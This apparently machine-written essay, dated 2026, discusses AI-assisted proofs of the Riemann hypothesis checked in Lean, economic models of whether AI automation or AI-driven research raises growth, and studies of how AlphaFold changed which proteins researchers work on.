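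The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. In a Lean proof, every definition and inference has to be explicit, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. Torres summarises four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed a week earlier to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement means the same as the English one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

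*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that checks run on computers at the University of Waterloo found no errors. All the files compiled, and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on. The day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

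Much of the length was unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A more readable edition has 300,000 lines. Alpöge had said that a written version of his proof ran to 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke, and that the real figure was about 60,000 pages.

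According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the argument starts with a weighted sum over primes. A zero to the right of the centre line would make this sum swing up and down by ever larger amounts. The proof shows that, in stretches arbitrarily far out, the sum never rises above a limit of roughly √x. An upward swing would break this limit, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry pairs zeros on the right of the line with zeros on the left, so there are none on the left either.

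The limit is the hard part. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found another proof of part of a related theorem, about equations in finite number systems, by constructing a function that vanishes many times over at each solution. Vanishing many times is a condition on derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. According to Alpöge, the new proof imitates this repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. He had worked towards this analogy for weeks, and Claude proposed that the chain should have about √x links.

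Mathematicians haven't yet settled whether the proof contains new concepts. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which sounds like vast recombination. The very long chain of lifts looks more like a new idea, but nobody can be sure how original it is until specialists have studied it. It is also unclear how to divide the credit. In Persiflage's *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist Frank Calegari calls Alpöge exceptionally adept at getting AI to prove theorems, and wonders how much of that is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power.

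### The proof with no AI

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) described the proof as "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been studying it for months and thought it looked good so far. The plan had been to spend a year polishing the draft before announcing it.

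Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil added a note saying that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof. The proof therefore can't be counted as an independent human solution unless Masullo fixes the reported problems. Persiflage objects that Vakil's post seemed to lend the draft his authority and encouraged the press to describe a battle between people and machines.

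Specialists can read Masullo's 940-page draft, but months of expert attention had not established that it was correct. Alpöge's original code, at 17 million lines, was far too long for anyone to read carefully, yet within a day independent checks had left almost no doubt that it was right. Readers may still learn from the draft's methods even if it turns out to be wrong, whereas they would have learned very little from reading the code.

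### Whether an unreadable proof is progress

Buzzard said of Alpöge's proof, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, think this is a reason not to celebrate. On their account, mathematicians value a proof because people can understand and share it. Such a proof lets readers see for themselves that a theorem holds and gives them ideas they can use elsewhere, while a proof that only a computer can follow does neither.

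The first of these complaints is weaker than the second. Anyone can run the kernel, several people did, and trusting it is a much smaller assumption than trusting a 940-page argument or its referees. Mathematicians have also long tolerated unreadable proofs. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map, and the theorem is now a standard result.

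The second complaint is the one that matters for innovation. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, had made it in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies are harming mathematics by pursuing famous problems as a benchmark.

Tao had explained the reasoning in August. He divides work on a problem into five stages: somebody finds a proof, somebody verifies it, somebody explains it clearly, the community digests and accepts it, and finally it enters the field's definitive theory, often in a simpler and more general form. For centuries, anyone who found a proof had usually made progress on the other stages. A mathematician who spends years on a proof understands it, trains students in its methods and can explain which steps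 were hard. AI can find and verify a proof without starting on the other stages, so the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of progress.

Tao expects AI to get better at explanation, but warns that prose can be too smooth. When people write proofs, they tend to take extra care over the step they found hardest, so the reader can see where to slow down. A polished AI proof can give trivial and difficult steps equal weight. Tao considers the last stage the most valuable, and notes that AI depends on it because the models learned their mathematics from theories that people had already organized well.

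If Tao is right, a proof that nobody digests adds a fact without adding much that later work can build on. The fact alone has some value, since many theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. In 1976, Gary Miller showed that a fast test for whether a number is prime never fails if the generalized hypothesis is true. But people outside mathematics mostly act as though the hypothesis were true already. Programmers, for example, have used a version of Miller's test for decades, so a proof would change nothing in their software.

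Experts have been making sense of these proofs quickly. Quanta noted in October that human experts had already understood the AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, unlike other recent AI proofs. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) extended the proof's method within a week. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives a shorter and more readable argument that uses quartic Gauss sums in place of cubic ones. Its boundary is 599/600, much weaker than 7/8, but it shows that the idea doesn't depend on the special number system OpenAI's model used. Being able to change one part of a proof and work out what still holds is a good sign that somebody understands it.

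The full hypothesis is harder but is following the same path. Within two days, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still rested on 13 unproved hypotheses. Later that month, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Baiying Liu, 2026) gave a full proof in ordinary mathematical prose. It follows Sernau's shorter arrangement and relies on published theorems, without referring to the Lean code. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) then shortened the analytic part further but did not derive the main arithmetic bound.

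In less than two weeks, code that nobody could read became a written proof that a specialist can check. In Tao's terms, this covers most of the third stage and the beginning of the fourth. De Toffoli and Duede's objection was a fair description of the proof on the day it appeared, but it is already less accurate.

That reply works much better for the Riemann hypothesis than for the other October results, because every number theorist wants to understand this one. Torres notes that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean checks on many of OpenAI's results. A formal check can also fail to cover the written argument it accompanies. In September OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and three researchers later showed that its Lean version did not match the written one, so the computer had not checked the proof people were reading.

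Expert attention is now the scarce resource. Tao calls this a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance and expects proofs to pile up at every stage after the first. If they do, many correct results will have little influence for years.

But the proofs can be useful before anyone has fully understood them. One of the October results was a lower limit on the size of certain simple logic circuits, and its proof contained a lemma that the AI survey classed as new. Xie combined the lemma with standard techniques and obtained a lower limit for a much wider class of circuits. The proof has yet to appear in full. If it holds up, the lemma is a small example of an idea that leads to the next one, which according to premise 4 only genuine innovation can provide.

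## Automation, new ideas and economic growth

A lemma that leads to another theorem doesn't create economic value by itself. Premise 4 is that lasting economic value comes from genuine innovation, and the argument concludes that automation brings only a one-off gain. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three older inventions to show why some technologies raise growth for much longer than others.

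The light bulb let people see better at work and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as firms installed it. Once nearly every workplace had bulbs, growth returned to its earlier rate, although output stayed higher. The dynamo, which turns mechanical power into electricity, first replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to a factory's machines. Because wires can go almost anywhere, firms then rearranged their factories, and each such improvement raised growth again. The compound microscope made research itself more productive by helping people make other discoveries.

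Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but they expect its effects to take time. They cite a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. They note that the light bulb doesn't fit its own category perfectly, because it created demand for electricity that led to central power stations.

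Suppose output per hour normally grows by 2% a year, and a new technology raises it by 10% over a decade. Growth will be about 3% a year during that decade and 2% afterwards. A technology that instead raised growth permanently from 2% to 2.5% would add only 5% after ten years and would take almost 20 years to add 10%. After 50 years, output per hour would be 28% higher than without it.

The first technology's gain also lasts. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so a 10% gain is worth about $3 trillion every year for as long as people keep using the technology. If "lasting economic value" means value that persists, premise 4 is false, because automation provides such value. The premise is plausible only if the phrase means lasting growth.

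### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives the best-known estimate of what AI will add by making existing work cheaper. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2% fewer resources. The paper therefore estimates AI's effect by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average saving on them.

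Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value. Based on a study of computer vision, he assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He averages the results of two experiments, one with writers and one with customer-service agents, to get a saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is 14.4% of their cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over the whole decade.

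According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, which adds up to 21.9% over ten years. With the gains Acemoglu estimates from AI, that would be 22.7%. He estimates that AI would add more to GDP than to productivity, 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because firms would also invest more.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on its two inputs. If firms found it profitable to use AI for all of the exposed tasks, the gain would be 2.9% instead of 0.66%. If the savings also doubled, it would be 5.7%. Both experiments used chatbots that are long obsolete. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his annual figure.

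Productivity data can't yet show how much AI adds to growth. The productivity growth that Frey cites for late 2025 is low, but total factor productivity often moves by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to any technology. We therefore can't use one year's figure to distinguish a gain of 0.07 points from a gain of 0.7. Forecasts differ even more, as in the Anthropic scenarios that Coyle cites.

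Acemoglu also leaves out any effect of AI on science. He mentions the advances in protein folding but says that large advances of this sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, quote this passage and disagree, arguing that AI is already changing how scientists search for ideas. Whoever is right, Acemoglu's figure isn't evidence for premise 4. He assumed that AI would do little except make existing work cheaper, so his result can't show that it will do nothing else.

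### How research turns into growth

Economists describe the link between research and growth with an idea production function. In a common version, the number of new ideas in a year is c × S^λ × A^φ, where S is the amount of research, A is the existing stock of ideas and c is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ is positive if old ideas make new ones easier to find, and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

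Dividing by A gives the growth rate of ideas, c × S^λ / A^β, where β = 1 − φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) show in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that ideas are getting harder to find in many industries. Chip makers, for example, need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling chip density at the same pace. Drawing on that work, Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and β at 3. With these values, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

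Growth is steady only if S^λ and A^β grow equally fast. The long-run growth rate of ideas is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of research. If λ/β is 1/3 and research grows by 3% a year, ideas grow by 1% a year.

Suppose AI suddenly doubles the amount of research, which then goes on growing by 3% a year as before. The growth of ideas jumps from 1% to 2%, then slowly falls back as ideas get harder to find. In the long run, the stock of ideas is 26% higher than it would have been (the cube root of 2 is 1.26), but its growth rate is the same. Now suppose instead that AI doubles nothing at first but raises the growth of research from 3% to 4.5% a year for good. The long-run growth of ideas then rises to 1.5%. The table follows both cases, using the formula above:

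| Years later | Research doubles once: growth of ideas | Stock of ideas above the old path | Research grows 4.5% a year: growth of ideas | Stock of ideas above the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 25 | 1.3% | 15% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 21% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 25% | 1.5% | 44% |

The one-off doubling stays ahead for about 67 years. Economists are right that only the second case changes the long-run growth rate, but anyone alive today would probably be better off with the first.

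### Faster growth from recombined ideas

The formula contains no term for how original the ideas are. In Weitzman's model, where every idea is a combination of older ones, growth can continue as long as people can pay to test the combinations. AI could therefore raise growth by taking over research tasks, even if every idea it helped produce were a recombination.

If AI takes over a batch of research tasks and then makes no further progress, the result resembles the one-off doubling. Suppose instead that each year it takes over 1.5% of the research tasks that people still do. The same researchers can then put about 1.5% more effort into each remaining task. If research can go only as fast as its slowest task, and the automated tasks are never the slowest, the effective amount of research grows by an extra 1.5% a year. Added to the original 3%, this gives the 4.5% in the table's second case.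 Growth rises without extra researchers or new ways of thinking.

Bazzichi and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where every innovation is a recombination and AI does part of the research. As AI improves, firms in the model may choose to combine more closely related ideas, so each innovation adds less. Knowledge can still grow faster because innovations arrive more often. For example, adding 3% every year produces faster growth than adding 4% every two years. But growth can slow if the combinations become narrow too quickly.

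A defender of premise 4 could reply that originality matters through its effect on β. If models only recombine, they may use up the good combinations faster than people would, so that ideas get harder to find more quickly. If β rose from 3 to 4, research would have to grow by 4% a year instead of 3% to keep ideas growing at 1%. The worry is reasonable, but nobody has shown that models have this effect, and the same worry applies to human recombination. New phenomena would ease the problem by supplying new components, and instruments that AI helps to run could find some of them.

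Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide research into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing a way to test it, and testing it. In their model, the productivity of science is the product of the productivities of the four stages, so doubling any one of them doubles the whole. Even if Wolf is right that models can't ask good questions, models could still double the output of science by making tests twice as productive. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl set β to zero in their idea production function, so a lasting doubling at any stage raises the growth rate permanently. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues is against that assumption. With β at 3, the same doubling would eventually leave the stock of ideas 26% higher than it would otherwise have been.

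### Rentosertib and the slow steps of research

Multiplying the four stages together is also generous, because it lets an improvement in one stage make up for slowness in another. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes that this is possible only to a limited extent and uses a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the slowest tasks. If two equally important tasks each have a productivity of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, their ordinary average becomes infinite, but their harmonic mean rises only to 2.

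Machines, materials and buildings account for about a third of research spending. Benjamin Jones calculates that research would progress 2.25 times as fast if all of them became infinitely productive. The money saved would raise spending on the remaining tasks by 50%, and eliminating the slow machine steps would speed up research by another 50%, which together give 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If AI made only half of these inputs infinitely productive, because laboratories would still need centrifuges and telescopes, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

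Automating researchers' own tasks makes much more difference. If infinitely productive machines also took over a quarter of those tasks, progress would be four times as fast, and if they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. These figures assume that the harmonic mean is the right average to use. The main evidence for it is a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, but that study looked at differences among the people on a team, so its findings may not apply well to machines.

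Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development, where experiments take up much of the work. One example is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI system to choose an enzyme to block and a generative model to design a molecule that blocks it. The company went from choosing the enzyme to testing the drug in people in about two and a half years, which often takes five or six.

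The human trials have been much slower. They began around the start of 2022. In a small mid-stage trial, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some. Insilico announced in September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in the Phase 3 trial, the large final test. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which would bring the human trials to about eight years. If AI had done all the earlier work in an afternoon, patients would get the drug two and a half years sooner, after about eight years instead of ten and a half.

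Choosing better molecules could still make trials more productive. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If AI picked molecules well enough to raise the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took just as long. Rentosertib can't show whether AI has done this, because one drug is very little evidence about a success rate, and it could still fail. If it works, it will be new and valuable in the ordinary sense, although a defender of premise 2 could describe it as a molecule made of familiar chemical groups that targets a known enzyme to treat a known disease.

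### Weak links in the whole economy

Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to everything the economy produces. In a talk quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), he says an ordinary desk now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet people are nowhere near that much more productive. His *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) attributes the gap to weak links. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. On his account, growth will speed up a great deal only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such steps.

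In Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends on many essential tasks, and doing more of one makes up only slightly for a lack of another. Software now does work that accounts for about 2% of GDP. If machines did all of that work at no cost, output would rise by about 2% at most. If they did all thinking work, worth about a third of GDP, the model's formula gives a gain of only 19%.

The second figure is too pessimistic because the calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. If they all moved into the jobs that people still did, and were as good at them as the people already there, the model would give a gain of about 48% with the same amount of capital. Even that is small for a change that would make all thinking work free, which shows how much the assumption about weak links matters.

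The same paper contains some of the best evidence against premise 4. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, within individual tasks, machines have been getting more productive at least three percentage points a year faster than people. A firm that automates a task therefore gains more than the initial saving, because the machine improves faster than the worker it replaces. If machines had kept improving but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in American business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

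The 87% figure depends on uncertain data and assumptions. Jones and Tonetti estimated how quickly firms had automated tasks by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. When they assumed that tasks were even harder to substitute for one another, the 87% fell to 57%. When they halved the rate of automation, machines' estimated advantage over people in American business almost disappeared.

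Frey reaches a different conclusion from Jones and Tonetti because he asks a different question. He imagines an economy that kept automating after 1800 but invented nothing new, while they consider one in which machines kept improving but took over no new tasks. Both economies would have grown much less than the real one, so automation and invention seem to depend on each other. Jones and Tonetti's model also has no category for new products, and treats an aeroplane as a better way of doing something people have always done. Frey can fairly object that this misses much of what invention has given people.

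Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* goes further than Jones and Tonetti. It accepts that new technology is essential for long-run growth, but argues that formal research and development contributes less to it than people suppose, and that the companies doing the research fail to capture most of its value. On this view, premise 4 is mistaken about where AI's value lies.

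To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti assume that the automation of both goods production and research depends on the model's stock of ideas. If the historical pattern continues, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without the acceleration. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. This second version fits the data badly, because it starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate. In the first version, the projections look the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or leave 3% to people forever.

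### Growth that feeds on itself

Incomes can't become infinite, so a model that predicts infinite output has stopped describing the economy by that point, but it can still be informative about the years before. Suppose the first doubling of some technology takes a year, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into five years. Doublings speed up like this only if each improvement increases research effort by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

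Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, argue that automating research could produce explosive growth through two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when advances in one field make research in others more productive. For example, better software can help engineers design better chips, which run more software. Economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. Together, the two may sustain explosive growth even where progress in one field is too slow to do so by itself.

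In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Growth then becomes infinite within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this explosion in growth if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. Charles Jones agrees that growth would accelerate once nearly all the weak links were gone, but he disagrees about how long that will take. None of these models can resolve the disagreement, because each takes the speed of automation from past trends or an assumption.

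The 5% is modest, but full automation of software research is a very strong assumption. Programs can write and test code quickly, yet people still have to decide what to build, and large experiments need computers that are in short supply. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also notes that models of this kind usually estimate what a huge number of AI researchers could achieve from past research, which grew much more slowly. But a thousand researchers working at once may make much less progress than one researcher with a thousand times as long, because many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

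An explosion in economic growth within six years of full automation would at least be easy to recognise. Output would have to grow faster every year, and the acceleration would have to appear in statistics on drugs, buildings and electricity as well as software. The history of rentosertib suggests medicine would be among the last to speed up.

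## Whether AI widens or narrows research

An idea production function includes how much research people do but not which questions they choose. That choice matters for premise 4 because the worry that AI will use up the good combinations depends on whether it draws researchers towards familiar questions or makes remote ones easier to study.

### If AI can only fill gaps

In *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, Gans assumes premise 1 and works out how scientists would respond. In his model, questions lie along a line, as drug doses do in his example. A guess at distance d from the nearer end of a gap of width X has an uncertainty of d(X − d)/X. People act on a guess only if its uncertainty is within some tolerance, and otherwise leave the question alone.

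Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the gap is 6 wide. The uncertainty at the midpoint is 3 × 3/6 = 1.5, which is too high. It falls to 1 at about 1.27 from either end, so people can use the two outer stretches but not the 3.46 in the middle. In general, the uncertainty at the midpoint is a quarter of the gap's width, so any gap wider than four times the tolerance has an unused middle (Gans, 2026, *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*).

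A question counts for 1 if people know its answer for certain, and for less the more uncertain they are, falling to 0 when their uncertainty reaches the tolerance. The questions in the gap of 6 add up to only 1.15, while those in a gap of 3 add up to 1.5. A scientist exploring beyond the last known answer does best to choose a question 3 away from it, because answering a closer one helps people with too few new questions, and answering a more distant one leaves them with poor guesses about the questions in between.

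Gans then adds an AI that answers every question perfectly inside any gap no wider than its range, and is no help anywhere else. A gap of 2 was worth 1.33 without AI. With an AI whose range is at least 2, it is worth the full 2. If research costs nothing, scientists respond like this:

| AI's range | Distance they choose | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, ignoring the AI | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2, matching the AI | 2 |
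| 4 | 4, farther than they would go alone | 4 |

Researchers start to choose gaps as wide as the AI's range when that range reaches 1.5, because a perfectly understood gap of 1.5 is worth as much as an imperfectly understood gap of 3. When the range is between 1.5 and 3, AI makes research less novel but more valuable. When it is above 3, AI makes research more novel too, even though the AI in the model can only interpolate. Premise 1 therefore doesn't imply that AI will keep science close to what it already knows.

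Gans's equations imply that the middle case never disappears, although he says it does once research is expensive enough. When the AI's range falls just short of the distance scientists would otherwise have chosen, they will always choose a slightly shorter distance, because they then get perfect answers across the whole gap. A higher research cost only shifts the ranges that the middle case covers, from 1.5 to 3 when research is free to about 0.9 to 2 when it is very expensive.

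AI also raises the value of work inside existing gaps. A discovery at the midpoint of the gap of 6 splits it into two gaps of 3, which together are worth 3. If an AI with a range of 3 can then fill both, they are worth 6.

In Gans's model, scientists care only about the immediate value of a discovery, whereas a planner would also count what later researchers can build on it. Scientists therefore start matching the AI before its range is long enough for the planner to want them to. Until it is, AI narrows research more than it should.

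We can't use the model to determine which case we are in, because nobody knows how to measure an AI's range in a field such as chemistry. The model also unrealistically assumes that an AI is perfect up to a limit and useless beyond it, although Gans argues that a gradual decline in performance would only blur the boundaries between the three cases.

*Growth in AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025) puts a similar AI into a model of the whole economy. An AI that spans wide gaps leads to exploratory research and faster long-run growth. One that spans only narrow gaps leads to incremental research, which may raise efficiency for a while but holds back new ideas. But Bazzichi and colleagues, summarizing Gans's work, note that very capable AI can spread knowledge so thinly that growth slows.

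### When rivals have AI too

Bazzichi and colleagues describe another way better AI could narrow research. In their model, a firm joins two existing ideas and has a monopoly on the result until another firm's innovation displaces it. Distant ideas are harder to join, but joining them adds more to knowledge and earns more. Bazzichi and colleagues assume that AI helps most with distant pairs, because it gives a firm access to fields that its own researchers don't know. If only one firm had AI, that firm would join ideas that are farther apart.

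But its rivals have AI as well, so every monopoly ends sooner. That reduces the value of all innovations and doesn't by itself favour near ones. The bias comes from another assumption, that a distant combination opens up more opportunities for everyone else and so attracts the rivals who will replace it. Joining physics to economics, for example, created a field in which many people could then work.

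Suppose firms discount future profits at 5% a year. A modest innovation earns 1 a year and rivals displace such innovations at a rate of 5% a year. A radical one earns 1.25, but because it attracts more rivals, the rate is 6.5%. The value of each is its annual profit divided by the sum of the two rates, which gives 10 for the modest innovation and 10.9 for the radical one. Now suppose AI makes all the rivals ten times as fast. The modest innovation is worth 1.82 and the radical one 1.79, so firms switch to modest innovations. (This leaves out the difficulty of the radical project, which AI reduces.)

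With a small amount of automation, the help with distant pairs can outweigh the threat from rivals, but the reverse can be true with a large amount. Firms may then try more distant combinations at first and return to nearer ones later. In the paper's model, more automation would never push firms towards nearer combinations if distant ones didn't attract extra rivals. That later shift therefore depends on the assumption that distant combinations attract extra rivals, which is plausible but which the paper doesn't test.

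The retreat is also less likely in universities than in firms. When a scientist opens up a field and others rush in, the newcomers usually cite the scientist's work, whereas a firm in the same position loses its customers.

### More work on neglected proteins

AlphaFold 2 offers a chance to observe what researchers do with AI. DeepMind put about 365,000 predicted protein structures online in July 2021 and the rest over the following year. The predictions added little for proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved, but for other proteins they were often the first good model of the protein's shape.

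Hill and Stein compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold with proteins that did not. They followed 546,646 proteins in a database whose curators link each protein to the important papers about it, and counted the papers published from 2017 to 2024, excluding those that reported structures. Only about 8% of the database's proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. These had 9 to 18 times as many papers as the others, depending on how one counts, so Hill and Stein compared the two groups' growth rates instead of the number of papers added.

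After the release, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the solved ones. By 2024 the difference was 35% to 40%. Research on the two groups had been growing at similar rates before the release, and by 2024 papers about unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold than papers about solved ones. Both facts make it less likely that something else caused the difference. When Hill and Stein used a much broader definition, counting a protein as solved if laboratories had solved another with at least 30% of the same amino acids, the effect shrank to between 7% and 17%.

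One of the papers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her group had found a protein on the egg, called Bouncer, that fertilisation requires, but didn't know how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions suggested that Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction, joins two other sperm proteins to form a structure that fits Bouncer, and the group then confirmed this in experiments. The prediction answered a known kind of question, but it led to a hypothesis that biologists had not considered.

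Drug research has not followed so far. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, an early step in finding a drug, and found no significant change for the unsolved proteins. Their estimate has a wide margin of error, and drug companies keep many of their tests private.

Biologists probably hadn't already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. A more likely explanation is that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to develop a drug. Before chemists look for a molecule that blocks a protein, someone has to show that the protein matters in a disease. Researchers knew that HIV needs its protease enzyme before they published the enzyme's structure in 1989, but regulators didn't approve the first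 drug that blocks it until 1995, even though the AIDS epidemic had made them hurry. By that standard, it is too early to expect medicines from structures that appeared in 2021 and 2022.

### More experiments, but fewer new folds

Mohnen and Gans studied the laboratories that solve protein structures, with which AlphaFold may compete. They followed 530,495 proteins from 2017 to 2025 and compared those that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, based on the share of each protein's amino acids that AlphaFold places with confidence.

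They estimate that laboratories deposited 41% more structures of a protein that AlphaFold covers fully than they would have without any coverage. For proteins with previously solved structures, the increase was 64%. Almost all proteins have some coverage, so comparing the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter is more realistic. The increases are then 14% and 21%, respectively.

Laboratories did not produce more first structures of proteins. The rate was 31% lower for fully covered proteins, although Mohnen and Gans treat that number cautiously. They also found a fall when they reran the analysis as if AlphaFold had come out in 2016, so part of the decline must have started before its actual release. The first structures that laboratories produced were more often of proteins with a solved relative.

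Structures that showed a known protein in a new shape rose by 41%, while structures from protein families with no solved member fell by 49% and new folds fell by 62%. New folds are rare, so the 62% drop is probably based on few cases.

Mohnen and Gans explain this with two opposing effects. A prediction makes some experiments less worthwhile because it already supplies much of what they would show. It makes others cheaper because a laboratory studying how a protein changes shape or binds a drug can start from the predicted fold. The first effect mostly applies to experiments that determine a protein's first structure, and the second to follow-ups. This fits what is known about AlphaFold 2, which normally predicts only one shape for a protein that has two, so experiments on the other shape can still add information.

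### The end of a long decline

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same archive of structures and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They grouped proteins with at least 70% of their amino acids in common and called a structure novel if the first structure from its group was deposited within the past year. They treated everything a team deposited on one day as a single project, then calculated the average share of novel structures in each period across 245,396 entries.

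Before AlphaFold, the share fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points higher than if the old trend had continued. Three and a half years of decline at the old rate would have lowered it by 4.2 points, so nearly all of this gain comes from the decline stopping rather than from a rise in novelty.

The change appeared among proteins that AlphaFold predicts with confidence, and Sun and colleagues found no clear change among the others. Papers that cite AlphaFold also covered 38% more novel proteins than papers that don't. This difference may not mean that AlphaFold led teams to novel proteins, because a team that has already chosen an unfamiliar protein has more need of a prediction and so may be more likely to cite AlphaFold.

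Sun and colleagues also found that AlphaFold users take on harder problems. The experiments in papers that cite AlphaFold produced blurrier data, and the structures in those papers agree less well with the data. This difference in agreement disappeared when Sun and colleagues compared structures built from equally sharp data, which suggests that it doesn't come from carelessness.

They then looked at 248,191 biomedical papers that use protein structures. The share that dealt with genes for proteins with unsolved structures had been falling, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above the old trend. Papers that did not use structures showed no such change. This agrees with Hill and Stein, who used a different database and comparison.

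### Why the AlphaFold studies disagree

| | Data | What they counted | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | 546,646 proteins, 2017–2024 | Papers, apart from structure reports | Proteins with and without an earlier structure | 16–25% more papers on unsolved proteins |
| Mohnen and Gans | 530,495 proteins, 2017–2025 | Experimental structures | Well-predicted and badly predicted proteins | 41% more structures, but no rise in first ones |
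| Sun and colleagues | 245,396 structures | Share of structures that are novel | The field and its own earlier trend | A fall of 1.2 points a year stopped |

Hill and Stein's result is compatible with Mohnen and Gans's because they studied different people. Biologists like Pauli use structures, so they benefit from free predictions. A laboratory that solves structures is, in effect, competing with AlphaFold. The same tool can therefore widen the work of its users while narrowing the work of the people who used to do the tool's job.

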